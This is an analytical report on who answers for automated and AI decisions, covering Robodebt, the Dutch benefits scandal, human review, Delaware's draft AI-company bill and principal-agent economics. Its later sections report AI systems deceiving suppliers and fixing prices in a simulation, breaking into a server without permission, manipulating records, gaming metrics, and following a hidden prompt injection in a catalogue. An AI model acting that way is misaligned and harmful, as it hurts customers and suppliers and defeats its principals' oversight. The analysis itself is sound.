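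Official documents that predate the plan deal with responsibility in general terms. The country's 2024 AI charter includes human oversight, and governance and accountability, among its twelve principles, but those principles do not specify which office must give reasons to someone whose licence application has been rejected. The 2021 data protection law is more specific and gives people a right to object to certain automated decisions. But as enacted, it exempts government data and the public authorities that process personal data, so it offers little help against a federal ministry.

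The UAE's forums are also weaker than Albania's. The Federal National Council, the nearest thing to a parliament, is mainly advisory, and the emirates' rulers appoint half of its forty members. Opposition politicians could not have challenged a cabinet decree in court there, as thirty-nine did in Albania. If most of the pressure to explain decisions has to come from inside the government, the orders that hand over each service need to specify who must explain decisions to whom.

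If a government sets a target for the share of its operations delegated to AI, officials can meet it fastest by delegating whatever is easiest to automate. Those may not be the decisions that the people affected can appeal. A tax reminder and a refusal of residence could each count as one service toward the target.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that automated decisions can go badly wrong even without AI. Between 2015 and 2019, the government compared the income that benefit claimants had declared each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match, the person had to explain the difference, often by finding payslips several years old. If they could not, a program spread the annual figure evenly across the fortnights.

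Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, or A$2,000 a fortnight. She then lost her job, claimed benefits from January to June and correctly declared no income. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, her income is A$1,000 a fortnight. The program therefore treats her as having hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she claimed benefits, and she receives a demand for money she never owed.

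The Royal Commission into Australia's Robodebt scheme, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this. It refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

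The government's first failure was not accounting for its actions. In 2014, its own lawyers doubted that averaging was lawful. In early 2015, officials told the responsible minister, Scott Morrison, that the proposal needed a change in the law. The Commission found that he advanced the proposal without passing on this warning, and so allowed the cabinet to be misled. It also found that officials later misled the Ombudsman, who was investigating complaints. Meanwhile, the government's letters shifted the burden of proof to the claimants.

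In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, found that averaging a person's income could not prove a debt. The department accepted the result for that claimant and did not appeal. Decisions at Carney's level of the tribunal were normally unpublished, but an appeal would have produced a public ruling. The government kept averaging other people's incomes until November 2019, 32 months later, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. The Royal Commission did not explain publicly what had happened until more than six years after Carney's decision.

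Individuals faced consequences only in 2024, when a public service inquiry found that twelve current and former officials had broken the code of conduct. Its penalties mostly could not be applied to those who had left or retired.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, parents took the tax authority to court over childcare benefits, and the courts sided with the authority. Parents could claim back part of what they spent on childcare but had to pay a share themselves. Under the authority's reading of the law, a parent who could not prove that she had paid her full share lost the benefit for the whole year. A family that had received €15,000 and could not account for €300 might have to repay all of it.

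The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld this reading until October 2019. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee reported in *Unprecedented Injustice* that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed the tax authority, ministers, the parliament that had passed such a harsh law and the judges who had kept applying it. Accountability failed most plainly at the judgement stage, because the forum that heard the parents applied a standard that made their ruin lawful.

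Parents also often could not find out what they had done wrong. In August 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families. The courts changed their approach two years later, and the government resigned in January 2021. Mark Rutte, who led that government, became prime minister again after the next election. Compensation has taken much longer than the resignation, and the authorities have recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

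People made the all-or-nothing rule, so software played a smaller part than the phrase "algorithm scandal" implies, but it did help choose whom the authority checked. A machine-learning model gave applications a risk score, and the Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model had unlawfully used whether an applicant held Dutch nationality. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand but, according to Amnesty International's 2021 report on the scandal, received no information about why a score was high.

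### Does a human reviewer help?

Robodebt took people out of most decisions, but putting them back may not be enough to fix the problem. Dutch officials examined high scores by hand, and the process still went wrong. Experiments on how people use automated advice help to explain why.

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid that usually warned them of problems. Students with the aid noticed about 59 per cent of the problems it missed, while students without it noticed about 97 per cent of the same problems. Having a usually reliable aid had made students less attentive, a classic case of automation bias.

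In three experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc asked 2,854 people in the Netherlands, including 1,345 civil servants, to make a staffing decision with advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. In one experiment, however, they followed advice from either source more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group. The civil servants did not show this pattern, but they took part soon after the Dutch benefits scandal and may have been unusually careful. The results are reassuring about blind faith in algorithms, but less informative about tired officials with heavy caseloads, because deciding one imaginary case in a survey involves no such pressure.

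Even attentive reviewers may add errors. Ben Green and Yiling Chen found in 2019 that people who saw an algorithm's risk predictions made more accurate predictions than people who didn't, but less accurate ones than the algorithm alone. The people who saw the predictions were also poor at judging how accurate the algorithm had been.

Suppose an AI system recommends refusing some benefit claims, and a human reviewer overrides some of those recommendations. Each override corrects an error if the recommendation was wrong and introduces one if it was right, so the reviewer reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the recommendations she overrides were wrong. If a tenth of the recommendations are wrong and she overrides 100 at random, she corrects 10 errors and introduces 90, on average.

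But the two errors are not equally harmful. If a wrongful refusal does c times as much harm as a wrongful payment, and p is the share of the reviewer's overrides that are correct, then overriding refusals reduces harm when pc > 1 − p, or equivalently when p > 1/(1 + c). If refusing an honest family is nine times as bad as paying a dishonest one, the threshold is a tenth, and even random overrides break even if a tenth of the refusals are wrong. The value of human review therefore depends on how the harms of the two errors are judged, as well as on how often the reviewer is right. An agency can estimate p by having a second team re-examine a sample of overrides from scratch. It should also sample the recommendations the reviewer accepted, to find errors she let through.

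The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, not just a person's presence. Under Article 14, developers must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The EU has postponed these duties, so there is little evidence of how regulators will apply them.

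These conditions are sensible, but they only give reviewers the opportunity to catch errors. An agency could meet most of them on paper with a training course and a stop button, even if its reviewers never caught one. The list of high-risk uses covers decisions on public benefits but does not mention procurement. If Albania, a candidate for membership, joined the EU, a tender system like Diella might fall outside the list.

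The EU's data protection regulation generally bans significant decisions based solely on automated processing. An agency might hope to avoid the ban by having someone sign each decision, but the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, about a German credit-rating company. It held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. This test is more useful than checking who signed the decision, because it considers what influenced the outcome.

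In 2022, Green reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies make flawed systems look safe while turning front-line staff into "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. He proposed requiring agencies to justify an algorithm before using it and to produce evidence that their proposed form of oversight works. This seems right for systems that make thousands of similar decisions, where an agency can test the oversight in a trial. It is harder to apply to rare decisions, because there may never be enough cases to measure a reviewer's performance.

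### The case for AI decision-makers

In some areas, human officials set a low standard for AI to meet. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study of American asylum decisions by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, found that one Miami judge granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants while another in the same court granted it to 88 per cent. Differences between the cases can hardly explain a gap that wide. A single AI system applying one standard would at least give similar people similar answers, and an auditor could check its consistency by running the same file through it twice.

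The drawback of consistency is that one mistake affects everyone. One faulty calculation in Australia harmed hundreds of thousands of people, many more than come before a harsh judge in Miami. The argument for consistency is therefore strongest where a forum can quickly find an error and reopen every affected case, which Australia failed to do for 32 months.

Delegating decisions to software could reduce corruption, because software doesn't take bribes or have relatives to favour. It also records what it did, if its designers make it do so. In a country where prosecutors suspect officials of writing tenders for favoured firms, a system that merely checks the terms could do a lot of good. The opportunity for corruption then moves to whoever sets the criteria, supplies the data or holds the administrator's password. Honest auditors have fewer such people to watch, but each of them is worth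 a larger bribe.

The political theorist Henrik Skaug Sætra considers a much more ambitious arrangement in a 2020 article, *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*. He imagines AI systems that are better than people at forming policy, and asks whether political theory gives reasons to refuse their help. He examines five objections: people may need to take part in politics to live a fully human life, government may need their participation to be legitimate, machines are not moral beings, their decisions may be opaque, and there may be nobody accountable for those decisions.

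Sætra concludes that none of these defeats the proposal, as long as people keep control of society's direction and fundamental goals and there are mechanisms for control and backup. He also thinks such a system could offer better ways to participate, since citizens could argue about what they want and leave the technical details to the machine. The defence is "shallow" because it assumes the machine has the necessary abilities and addresses only some of the possible harms.

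Sætra's reply depends on separating goals from means, which the Australian and Dutch cases suggest is hard to do. Few voters object to recovering overpaid benefits or stopping fraud. The harm came from the means, such as income averaging and the all-or-nothing repayment rule. A citizen who had approved only the goal would have had no say in the means that ruined people. Sætra could answer that a good enough system would have chosen better means, but his argument would then rest on the system's competence, which someone would still have to check. His argument depends mostly on his proviso about control, and the officials who write the order delegating a decision must specify what that proviso requires.

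### What a delegation order should name

The order should begin by citing the legal provision that allows the office to make this kind of decision. If Australian officials had been required to publish a legal basis for averaging before sending the first letter, the doubts of 2014 would have been hard to ignore. The order should also state which part of the decision the system performs, precisely enough to distinguish checking the terms of a tender from awarding the contract.

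The order should then name the responsible office, which should be an existing post that somebody holds. If one body makes the individual decisions and another runs the system, the order needs to name both and say which must find and repair faults that affect many cases. In Albania, for example, a municipality might make the decisions while the prime minister runs the system. The named office also needs access to the system's records, including those a contractor keeps. Without them, it will be no better able to answer questions about the system than Air Canada was about its chatbot.

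The route of appeal matters most to the person affected. Each decision should state where and by what date to appeal, and give reasons specific enough to dispute. The office should have to show that the debt or refusal is correct, since it has the data. A ruling against the system's method should also apply to people who never appealed. The order could require the office, within 30 days of such a ruling, either to appeal publicly or to stop using the method and review earlier decisions. Under that rule, the Australian government would have had to decide by April 2017 whether to defend averaging in public or stop using it.

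Finally, the order should give the authority to suspend the system to someone who does not depend on its success. A prime minister who has promised tenders free of corruption would find it hard to announce that the software has failed. An auditor or ombudsman could hold the power instead, with the right to use it before an investigation is complete and a duty to publish reasons within a few days. The order must also specify what happens to pending cases during a suspension. For benefits, the safest default is to keep paying, because the office can recover an overpayment later, but a family that loses its home may not get it back.

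## Assigning responsibility when an AI system runs a company

A public authority that delegates a decision usually remains answerable for it, because the law gave the power to that authority. Company law, by contrast, lets people create a separate legal person that owes its own debts, so its owners can lose only what they invested. In Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, a committee has drafted a law that would let an AI system manage such a company.

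### What limited liability already does

Suppose Ana puts $50,000 into a limited liability company (LLC), a common form for small American businesses, and opens a bakery. Two years later the company owes $300,000. Its creditors can take the ovens and the bank balance, but they can't take Ana's house, because the debt is the company's. The rule is useful because it lets people invest in businesses they have no time to watch.

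Limited liability is harder on some creditors than on others. The bank that lent the bakery money could have charged more interest or asked Ana for a personal guarantee, but a cyclist knocked down by the bakery's van had no chance to negotiate.

However, limited liability doesn't protect people from liability for their own wrongdoing. The cyclist can sue the driver as well as the company, and perhaps Ana too if she sent the driver out on bald tyres. In rare cases, a court will also "pierce the veil" and make an owner pay the company's debts, typically because she used the company for fraud or treated its money as her own. If software drives the van and manages the bakery, there may be no person who did the harm for the cyclist to sue, so it matters much more how much money the company has.

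### Bayern's argument

From 2014 onwards, the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that software could control an American company without any change in the law. LLC statutes leave most matters to the operating agreement, a contract that sets out how the company makes its decisions. Bayern's method uses that freedom:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member, or owner.
2. She adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides.
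3. She leaves the company, which now has no members but still has to follow the agreement.

The program directs the LLC, which is a legal person, but never becomes one itself. Under many statutes, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern read the model statute as letting an LLC's operating agreement override this rule. As an alternative, he suggested that two LLCs could own each other, so that each had a member.

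The lawyer Matthew Scherer objected that courts would be unlikely to read the statutes this way. A 2023 article in *Science* was closer to Bayern's view, arguing that nothing in several states' law clearly stops an AI system from running a company, according to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*. John Nay, who co-wrote the article, now heads Norm AI, a company that encodes law into AI systems and works with Delaware on the proposal. Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told the state's AI commission that an AI system probably could not form an LLC in the first place, because of the "human touches" in existing rules, according to Government Technology.

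A statute's silence is weak evidence that a judge would accept an ownerless company. But Bayern's first two steps work even if Ana skips the third and stays on as the member. She can promise to follow the program's decisions and keep her limited liability. Supporters of a new law therefore can't argue that AI systems currently have no way to run a business.

### Who owns and who manages Delaware's "Artificial Intelligence Company"

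The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) is a draft bill dated 2 June. It would create a kind of company called an Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) and a temporary "regulatory sandbox" for testing it.

An AIC has exactly one member, who designates an AI system as its manager. The company can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and pursue any lawful purpose except banking. If it loses its manager, the member must run the business personally until she designates a replacement, which she must do within 30 days.

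The draft would block Bayern's more exotic arrangements for AICs, because an AIC with no member dissolves and one AIC cannot be the member of another. The general rules allow a human member, but only organisations can apply to the trial. Each AIC in the trial would therefore belong to another Delaware entity, whose own owners will usually have limited liability as well.

The draft also addresses a problem from *Quoine v B2C2*, in which the judges had to determine what a program knew by considering what its programmer knew. It presumes that the AI system and the company know any fact that the system holds or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the system intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could foresee. The victims of the assistant that broke into a server would therefore no longer need to find a human who had planned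 the break-in. The presumption about knowledge may be too broad, because a model trained on much of the internet can derive many facts that no human manager would have thought to look up.

### Capital and the member's protection

The member has to put in enough cash, or securities that she can quickly sell, to make the company "adequately capitalized". This means the company must be able to keep operating and pay its debts on time, and have enough capital for its type of business. It must also hold at least a minimum amount of cash set by the Secretary of State, and its assets must exceed its liabilities by more than that amount. The draft doesn't specify the minimum. An ordinary Delaware LLC has no such requirement.

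In return, only the AIC is liable for its debts. A claimant cannot make the member pay merely because the company was her instrument or acted for her, provided it had adequate capital at the time of the act. She loses this protection if she used the company to commit fraud or wilfully break the law, or let it do business that she knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose. She also remains liable for her own conduct under other law, so a victim might argue that she was careless in choosing or configuring the system.

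The draft's requirement that the member add capital is hard to reconcile with its limit on her liability. Suppose an AIC with $1 million leaks customer data and owes the victims $10 million. One clause requires the member to keep adding money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and another lets creditors enforce that duty. Read literally, these clauses would make her cover the whole $10 million. But the draft also provides that she is not liable for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" merely because she is the member. A court might enforce the duty to add money because it is more specific. That would leave little of the limited liability that supporters advertise, so a court might equally decide that legislators cannot have intended it.

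### Records, disclosure and the trial

The AI system must document every action in a signed record. The company's owner must keep the records for at least two years after leaving the trial and show them to the Secretary of State on request. State Representative Krista Griffith, who sits on the subcommittee behind the draft, said an attorney would review the records, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), from the Canadian law firm Fasken, also describes limits in the software that the system must check before acting. The June draft requires neither the attorney's review nor the software limits, though the committee running the trial could add them by rule.

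Before dealing with anyone, the company must disclose who owns it, that the law limits its owner's liability, that the state does not endorse it, and when the trial will end. It must also explain how to complain and state that Delaware's Court of Chancery will hear any dispute. During the trial it may test its business only with other organisations. This excludes consumers, who would be least able to judge the risk. Neither the disclosure nor the restriction helps an outsider like the cyclist, and applicants only have to describe the risks that such people face.

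The programme would last 30 months, and each test could run for at most 24 months. A committee with ten voting members would decide which companies to admit. It could exempt them from particular regulations if the agency in charge agreed, though not from criminal or consumer protection law.

The Secretary of State, or someone she designates, could suspend a company at once and order its dissolution. She would need reasonable grounds to believe that its owner was breaking the law, going beyond the approved test or harming the interests of the state or its residents. Applicants must also swear that they can shut their AI system down. The suspension power is strong, but its weakness is that the same official promotes the scheme, sets the minimum capital, chairs the committee and appoints two of its members. A suspended company can appeal only to that committee, and the draft gives no appeal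 to a victim who thinks the Secretary should have suspended a company.

Most records that companies submit would also be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. The committee must publish a final report but need not publish anything earlier. Four legislators would sit on it as nonvoting members with a duty of confidentiality, so a legislator who learned of a serious failure would have trouble asking about it in public.

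### The dispute over the proposal

The best argument for the AIC is that it gives a victim someone to sue. In *Agents, Inc*, the legal scholar Kevin Werbach argues that the law needs ways to identify responsible actors, trace causation, attribute authority and, for risky activities, make sure money is available. An AIC would have a registered name, a log and a cash reserve. The victims of the break-in could have claimed against it without first working out whether the model, the browser tool or Alice's instructions were at fault.

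Patibanda-Sanchez denies that the purpose is to shield anyone. According to WHYY's *'Not putting brakes on'*, she said the state is trying to define "where exactly liability lands". Supporters also argue that AI-run businesses are coming anyway and will move offshore if they have no legal form.

Critics reply that a company with human managers already gives victims someone to sue. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the idea a "solution in search of a problem". Fasken adds that managers behave well partly because they have consciences and could lose their jobs, reputations or liberty. With an AIC, the threat of losing money might be the only pressure left. This seems to be the strongest objection, because the draft's logs and capital rules could also apply to companies that keep a human manager. Supporters would have to show that removing the manager is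 itself beneficial.

The logs are also less useful than they seem, because the AI system writes them. Fasken cites recent incidents in which AI systems manipulated records. A fraudulent bookkeeper creates the same problem, and the usual remedy is for someone else to keep a second set of records.

TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Representative James Comer wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, on 26 October 2026 about the state's proposal to let AI agents run companies. Comer, a Kentucky Republican, chairs the main investigative committee of the US House of Representatives. He feared that the proposal could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for "reckless harmful actions", and warned that hidden interests might use state rules to lock out competitors. He asked for documents going back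 to January 2025, including internal AI chat logs, by 9 November, according to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency*.

Meyer's public answer did not address liability. He questioned why a Kentucky congressman was writing to him five days before an election, and said Delaware would "wait a few days till the political winds die down". The complaint about secrecy has some substance, though the letter's timing may well have been political. The state had declined to explain to WHYY its relationship with Norm AI, and Delaware Public Media found that the state had paid the company $10,000 for consulting in September.

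Comer's inquiry may not last, because Democrats won the House in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*) and will choose the committee chairs from January. But some Delaware Democrats share Comer's concern. State Representative Frank Burns thinks the liability protection will encourage riskier models.

On 19 November the bill was still a draft and had not been introduced in the legislature, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). Delaware's wider AI Commission had questions about it, and the legislature returns in January 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house to pass.

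### States that say no

By contrast, Idaho barred legal personhood for AI in 2022, and Utah told its public bodies in 2024 not to grant or recognise it. Both laws also cover things like animals and parts of the natural environment, because some campaigners want courts to recognise rights for rivers and lakes.

Bans on AI personhood may not affect an AIC much. Under the Delaware General Assembly draft, the company is the legal person and owns the property, while the AI system only manages it. Such a ban leaves open what a company with an AI manager may do.

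Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would address this arrangement more directly by forbidding AI systems to own property or serve as a company's director, officer or manager. Delaware requires the directors of an ordinary corporation to be natural persons. Such a rule ensures that there is a person a court can question, but a director who approves whatever the software proposes would be responsible only in name, like the mayor who signs Diella's recommendations.

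### What happened when AI systems ran shops

Trials with tiny businesses give some evidence of how AI systems manage them. In Project Vend, the AI developer Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had a Claude model run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The model chose the stock, set prices, looked for suppliers and talked to customers, while people filled the shelves. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to under $800. The model sold metal cubes at a loss, let Anthropic staff talk it into discounts, and told customers to pay into an account it had invented.

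In a second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, newer models had better tools for tracking stock and costs, and another AI system acted as chief executive. The business mostly made money, but the models were still easily led into proposals that would break the law. They were ready to agree a forward price for onions until someone mentioned that US law has banned onion futures since 1958, and they offered a security job at less than California's minimum wage. That winter, journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded the AI running a similar machine to give away nearly all its stock, partly by showing it forged board documents.

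The shops' customers were mostly people who enjoyed testing them, so the losses are weak evidence of how the shops would do in ordinary trade. Models have also improved quickly since. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average in Andon Labs' simulation of a year in the vending business. It had instructions to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and Andon Labs reported that it promised refunds it did not pay, lied to suppliers and fixed prices with rivals. Nobody lost real money, but the result suggests that the harm from a more capable manager could fall on customers and suppliers, rather than mainly on the owner.

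Andon Labs has since moved to a real shop, Andon Market, which opened in San Francisco in April 2026. An AI system called Luna decides what to stock, sets the prices and hires the staff, as Quinn describes.

### A firm too poor to be deterred

The threat of paying compensation may not give anyone enough reason to prevent an AI-run company from causing serious harm. A firm cannot lose more than it has, so it ignores the part of any harm that it could never pay for. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 article.

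Suppose an AI-run company has a 5 per cent chance of causing $10 million of harm, and that care such as better testing would lower the chance to 1 per cent. The care costs $0.2 million and reduces the expected harm by $0.4 million, from $0.5 million to $0.1 million, so it is worth taking.

Suppose the company holds only $1 million. It expects to pay 5 per cent of that, or $0.05 million, if it takes no care, and $0.01 million if it does. Taking care would save only $0.04 million, so the company takes none.

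More generally, let p be the chance of harm without care, q the chance with care, c the cost of care, and A the amount the firm can lose, up to the full harm. The firm takes care only if (p − q)A ≥ c. In this example, 0.04 × A must be at least $0.2 million, so the firm takes care only if it can lose at least $5 million.

Shavell also showed that such firms do too much of the risky activity. Even with proper care, this business costs society $0.3 million in care and expected harm, so it is worth running only if it earns more than that before these costs. The poor company takes no care and expects to pay only $0.05 million, so it will run the business even if it earns just $0.06 million before that payment.

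The argument assumes that whoever decides how much care to take wants to avoid losing money. Sanctions probably do not motivate an AI system in this way, but the company's owner chooses and configures the system, so she is the one who needs the incentive.

### Capital, insurance and owner liability

A minimum capital of $5 million would give the company in the example just enough reason to take care, but if the accident happened anyway, the victims would recover only half of their $10 million loss. The right minimum also depends on facts that regulators rarely know, such as the cost of care. If care cost $0.3 million instead of $0.2 million, it would still be worth taking, but the company would need $7.5 million at stake. A minimum high enough for dangerous businesses would exclude a harmless one like Luna's shop, so a sensible rule would vary the minimum by activity. Delaware's requirement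 of "sufficient capital" for the business allows this but gives little guidance on setting the amount.

Compulsory insurance can achieve more while tying up less money. If the company has to insure against the full $10 million, and the insurer can check whether it takes care, a fair premium is $0.5 million without care and $0.1 million with it. Spending $0.2 million on care then saves the company $0.4 million in premiums. Because it has to pay the premium, the company must also count the cost of the risk before starting the business.

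Insurance gives the company even less reason to be careful if the insurer cannot check its precautions. The premium is then the same with or without precautions, so a fully insured company saves nothing by taking them and no longer risks even its own $1 million. A deductible helps only a little, since a company that holds $1 million can't pay the first $5 million of a claim.

Insurers may also refuse to sell cover. RSE Magazine's *Delaware* counts 2,369 filings in force in 49 American states by mid-2026 that exclude generative AI from cover. It doesn't break the number down, so it is unclear how many policies this affects. Where no insurer sells cover, a requirement to buy it amounts to a ban. Results from the Delaware trial could help insurers set prices, which is a good reason to publish them. Under the draft, an AIC may buy insurance to protect its owner but does not have to insure the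 people it might harm.

The remaining option is to make the owner pay what the company can't. An owner with $50 million would have the full $10 million at stake and would choose to spend the $0.2 million on care. The usual objection to unlimited liability, that it would scare off investors who have no influence over the business, is weaker here because an AIC has a single owner, which selected the AI system and can switch it off.

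Owner liability fails if the owner is itself a shell company with few assets. Delaware's draft requires applicants to prove they have adequate capital when they apply, but a parent company could still keep most of its wealth elsewhere. A guarantee from the parent, which Fasken mentions as a possibility, would deal with this.

Legislators could make the draft much stronger by resolving the conflict between its two clauses on capital. If they let victims enforce the owner's duty to add money, up to the full amount of the harm, an owner that could afford to pay would have reason to take care. Otherwise, the incentive to take care would depend largely on the minimum capital the Secretary of State sets, and a company that meets a minimum of $1 million could still save $0.2 million by skipping the tests.

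## Supervising a delegated AI system with principal-agent analysis

An owner or official who is liable for an AI system's mistakes has a reason to supervise it, but she must decide what to check and how much to spend on checking. Economists have studied the same problem among people since the 1970s. They call whoever delegates a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent. For example, shareholders delegate to a manager, and a patient delegates to a surgeon. Economists analyze what the principal loses because the agent knows more than she does and may want something different.

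### What the principal cannot see

Before the two sides make a deal, the agent may know things about itself that the principal can't find out. For example, the seller of a used car knows whether it is sound, but buyers don't, so they offer only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then stop selling, which lowers the average. Economists call this problem of hidden information adverse selection.

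Hidden action, or moral hazard, arises after the deal is made. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates it with a gold mine whose owner can't see how hard her miner works. If he works hard, he has a two-thirds chance of a find worth $2,000, and otherwise brings in $500. If he shirks, the chance of a find falls to one third. A fixed wage gives him no reason to work hard, so he shirks, and the owner expects to take in $1,000 before wages. But she can pay for a result that hard work makes more likely. A $100 bonus for a find makes hard work worth about $33 more to him on average. If he would accept less than that for the extra effort, he works hard, and the owner expects about $1,433 after the bonus and before the fixed wage.

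An office that buys an AI system to screen benefit claims faces both problems. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt notes that a buyer may not know beforehand whether a general-purpose system can do a specialised task, and may not be able to tell afterwards whether it did the task well. Gabison and Xian point out that a model's behaviour can change when someone rewords an instruction without changing its meaning, so a successful demonstration is weaker evidence than a new employee's good trial week.

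### The costs of delegation

In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Michael Jensen and William Meckling divided the costs of delegation into three parts. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends on watching and restricting the agent. Bonding costs are what the agent spends on reassuring her, for example by paying for an audit or promising compensation. The residual loss is what she loses because the agent still makes decisions she would not have made.

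A manager who owns his whole firm pays the full price of a £10,000 carpet for his office. If he sells 90 per cent of the shares, the carpet costs him only £1,000, so he may buy it even if it is worth £2,000 to him. The other shareholders could stop him by checking every invoice, but this might cost more than the carpet. So the cheapest arrangement usually leaves some residual loss.

A principal can suffer a residual loss even when its AI system gains nothing. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give the invented example of a manufacturer whose AI system may order supplies worth up to 50,000 rupees at a time. A seller's catalogue page contains hidden instructions to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The system follows them and places forty orders at 20 per cent above the market price before the monthly review. The manufacturer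 sees the orders but not the information or reasoning behind them. The limit on the value of each order, which is a form of bonding, doesn't restrict the number of orders.

### When a penalty deters

A penalty deters deliberate misconduct if the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty is at least as large as the gain:

p × F ≥ g

Suppose a vendor can save £200,000 by skipping safety tests, and the penalty for skipping them is £1 million. The vendor has reason to run the tests if the chance of getting caught is at least 20 per cent. Doubling the penalty would lower that threshold to 10 per cent, but only if the vendor could pay £2 million.

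Detection is often the weaker part. Darapaneni and colleagues consider an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and notices 80 per cent of the faults in those she inspects. Her chance of finding a particular fault is 32 per cent in one audit and about 69 per cent over three. She can raise these chances without more staff by inspecting the controls most likely to fail.

The condition applies only to deliberate misconduct. An honest mistake brings no gain to weigh against a penalty, so penalties can prevent it only by making somebody more careful.

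### Rewarding only what can be measured

A bonus for one part of an agent's job can make her do the other parts worse. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed this in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Suppose a caseworker closes claims and helps confused claimants fix their forms, but her office counts only the closed claims. On a flat salary she doesn't mind how she divides her time, so she spends ten of her forty hours helping people, as her manager asked. The office then introduces a bonus of £3 per closed claim. She closes four an hour, so she now loses £12 in bonuses for each hour she spends helping.

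In the simplest version of the model, the agent's pay is s + bx, where s is the salary, x is the effort on measured work and b is the bonus rate. The burden on her depends only on her total effort, however she divides it. Each extra unit of effort earns her b on measured work and nothing on other work, so any bonus above zero draws all her effort into measured work. If the office needs both kinds of work, the best bonus may be zero, even when it can count closed claims perfectly. A zero bonus works only because people will usually do a reasonable amount of work for a salary.

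Developers train AI systems by rewarding them for scores, so a system, like a human agent, can do well on the measure without doing what its principal wants. Kolt gives the example of a system that runs an online shop profitably by using dubious practices that are hard to measure. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a system that is told to resolve customers' complaints quickly and closes them without resolving them. Both are examples of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target.

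A flat salary has no obvious equivalent for a machine. Holmström and Milgrom's other remedy, putting the measurable tasks in one job and the unmeasurable ones in another, transfers better. The office could let the system check arithmetic and have caseworkers help claimants, provided it doesn't later cut the caseworkers because nobody measures their work.

### Instructions that leave things out

A principal could avoid these problems by specifying the agent's actions and pay in every possible situation. Economists call this a complete contingent contract, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why people almost never write one. They can't foresee every situation, and it costs too much to cover even those they can foresee. Courts also can't enforce terms about things that nobody can verify. For example, a contract to deliver 100 pounds of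 peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't say what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

The same limits apply to the reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour in training. Its designers can't think of everything either, and current methods can't teach some of the things they care about. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that mistakes in the reward are routine and largely unavoidable. When the reward differs from what people want, the system may score well at their expense, even if it is far too simple to plan a deception.

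People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill the gaps. Nobody has to tell a new caseworker not to shred difficult claims. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building AI systems that can draw on the same norms. Today's chat assistants do this much better than the systems of 2018, because they learn from huge amounts of human writing. But an assistant can recognise an unwritten term and still disobey it. Alice's assistant judged that it should ask her before breaking into the server, then broke in without asking.

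Another economic solution to hidden action is to sell the project to the agent. A tenant farmer who pays a fixed rent and keeps the whole harvest needs no supervision to work hard. An AI system owns nothing and can't buy the project, but its vendor can take on a similar risk by paying for every error the system makes. The vendor then has good reason to prevent errors, though only those that someone discovers and can prove.

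### What changes when the agent is an AI system

Kolt uses economic theory and the law of agency as analogies, since American law does not currently recognise a computer program as an agent. He doubts that pay or the threat of dismissal would motivate an AI system any better than a fine would. Developers might make it want money, but a booking assistant that wanted money for itself would have a reason to take commissions from hotels.

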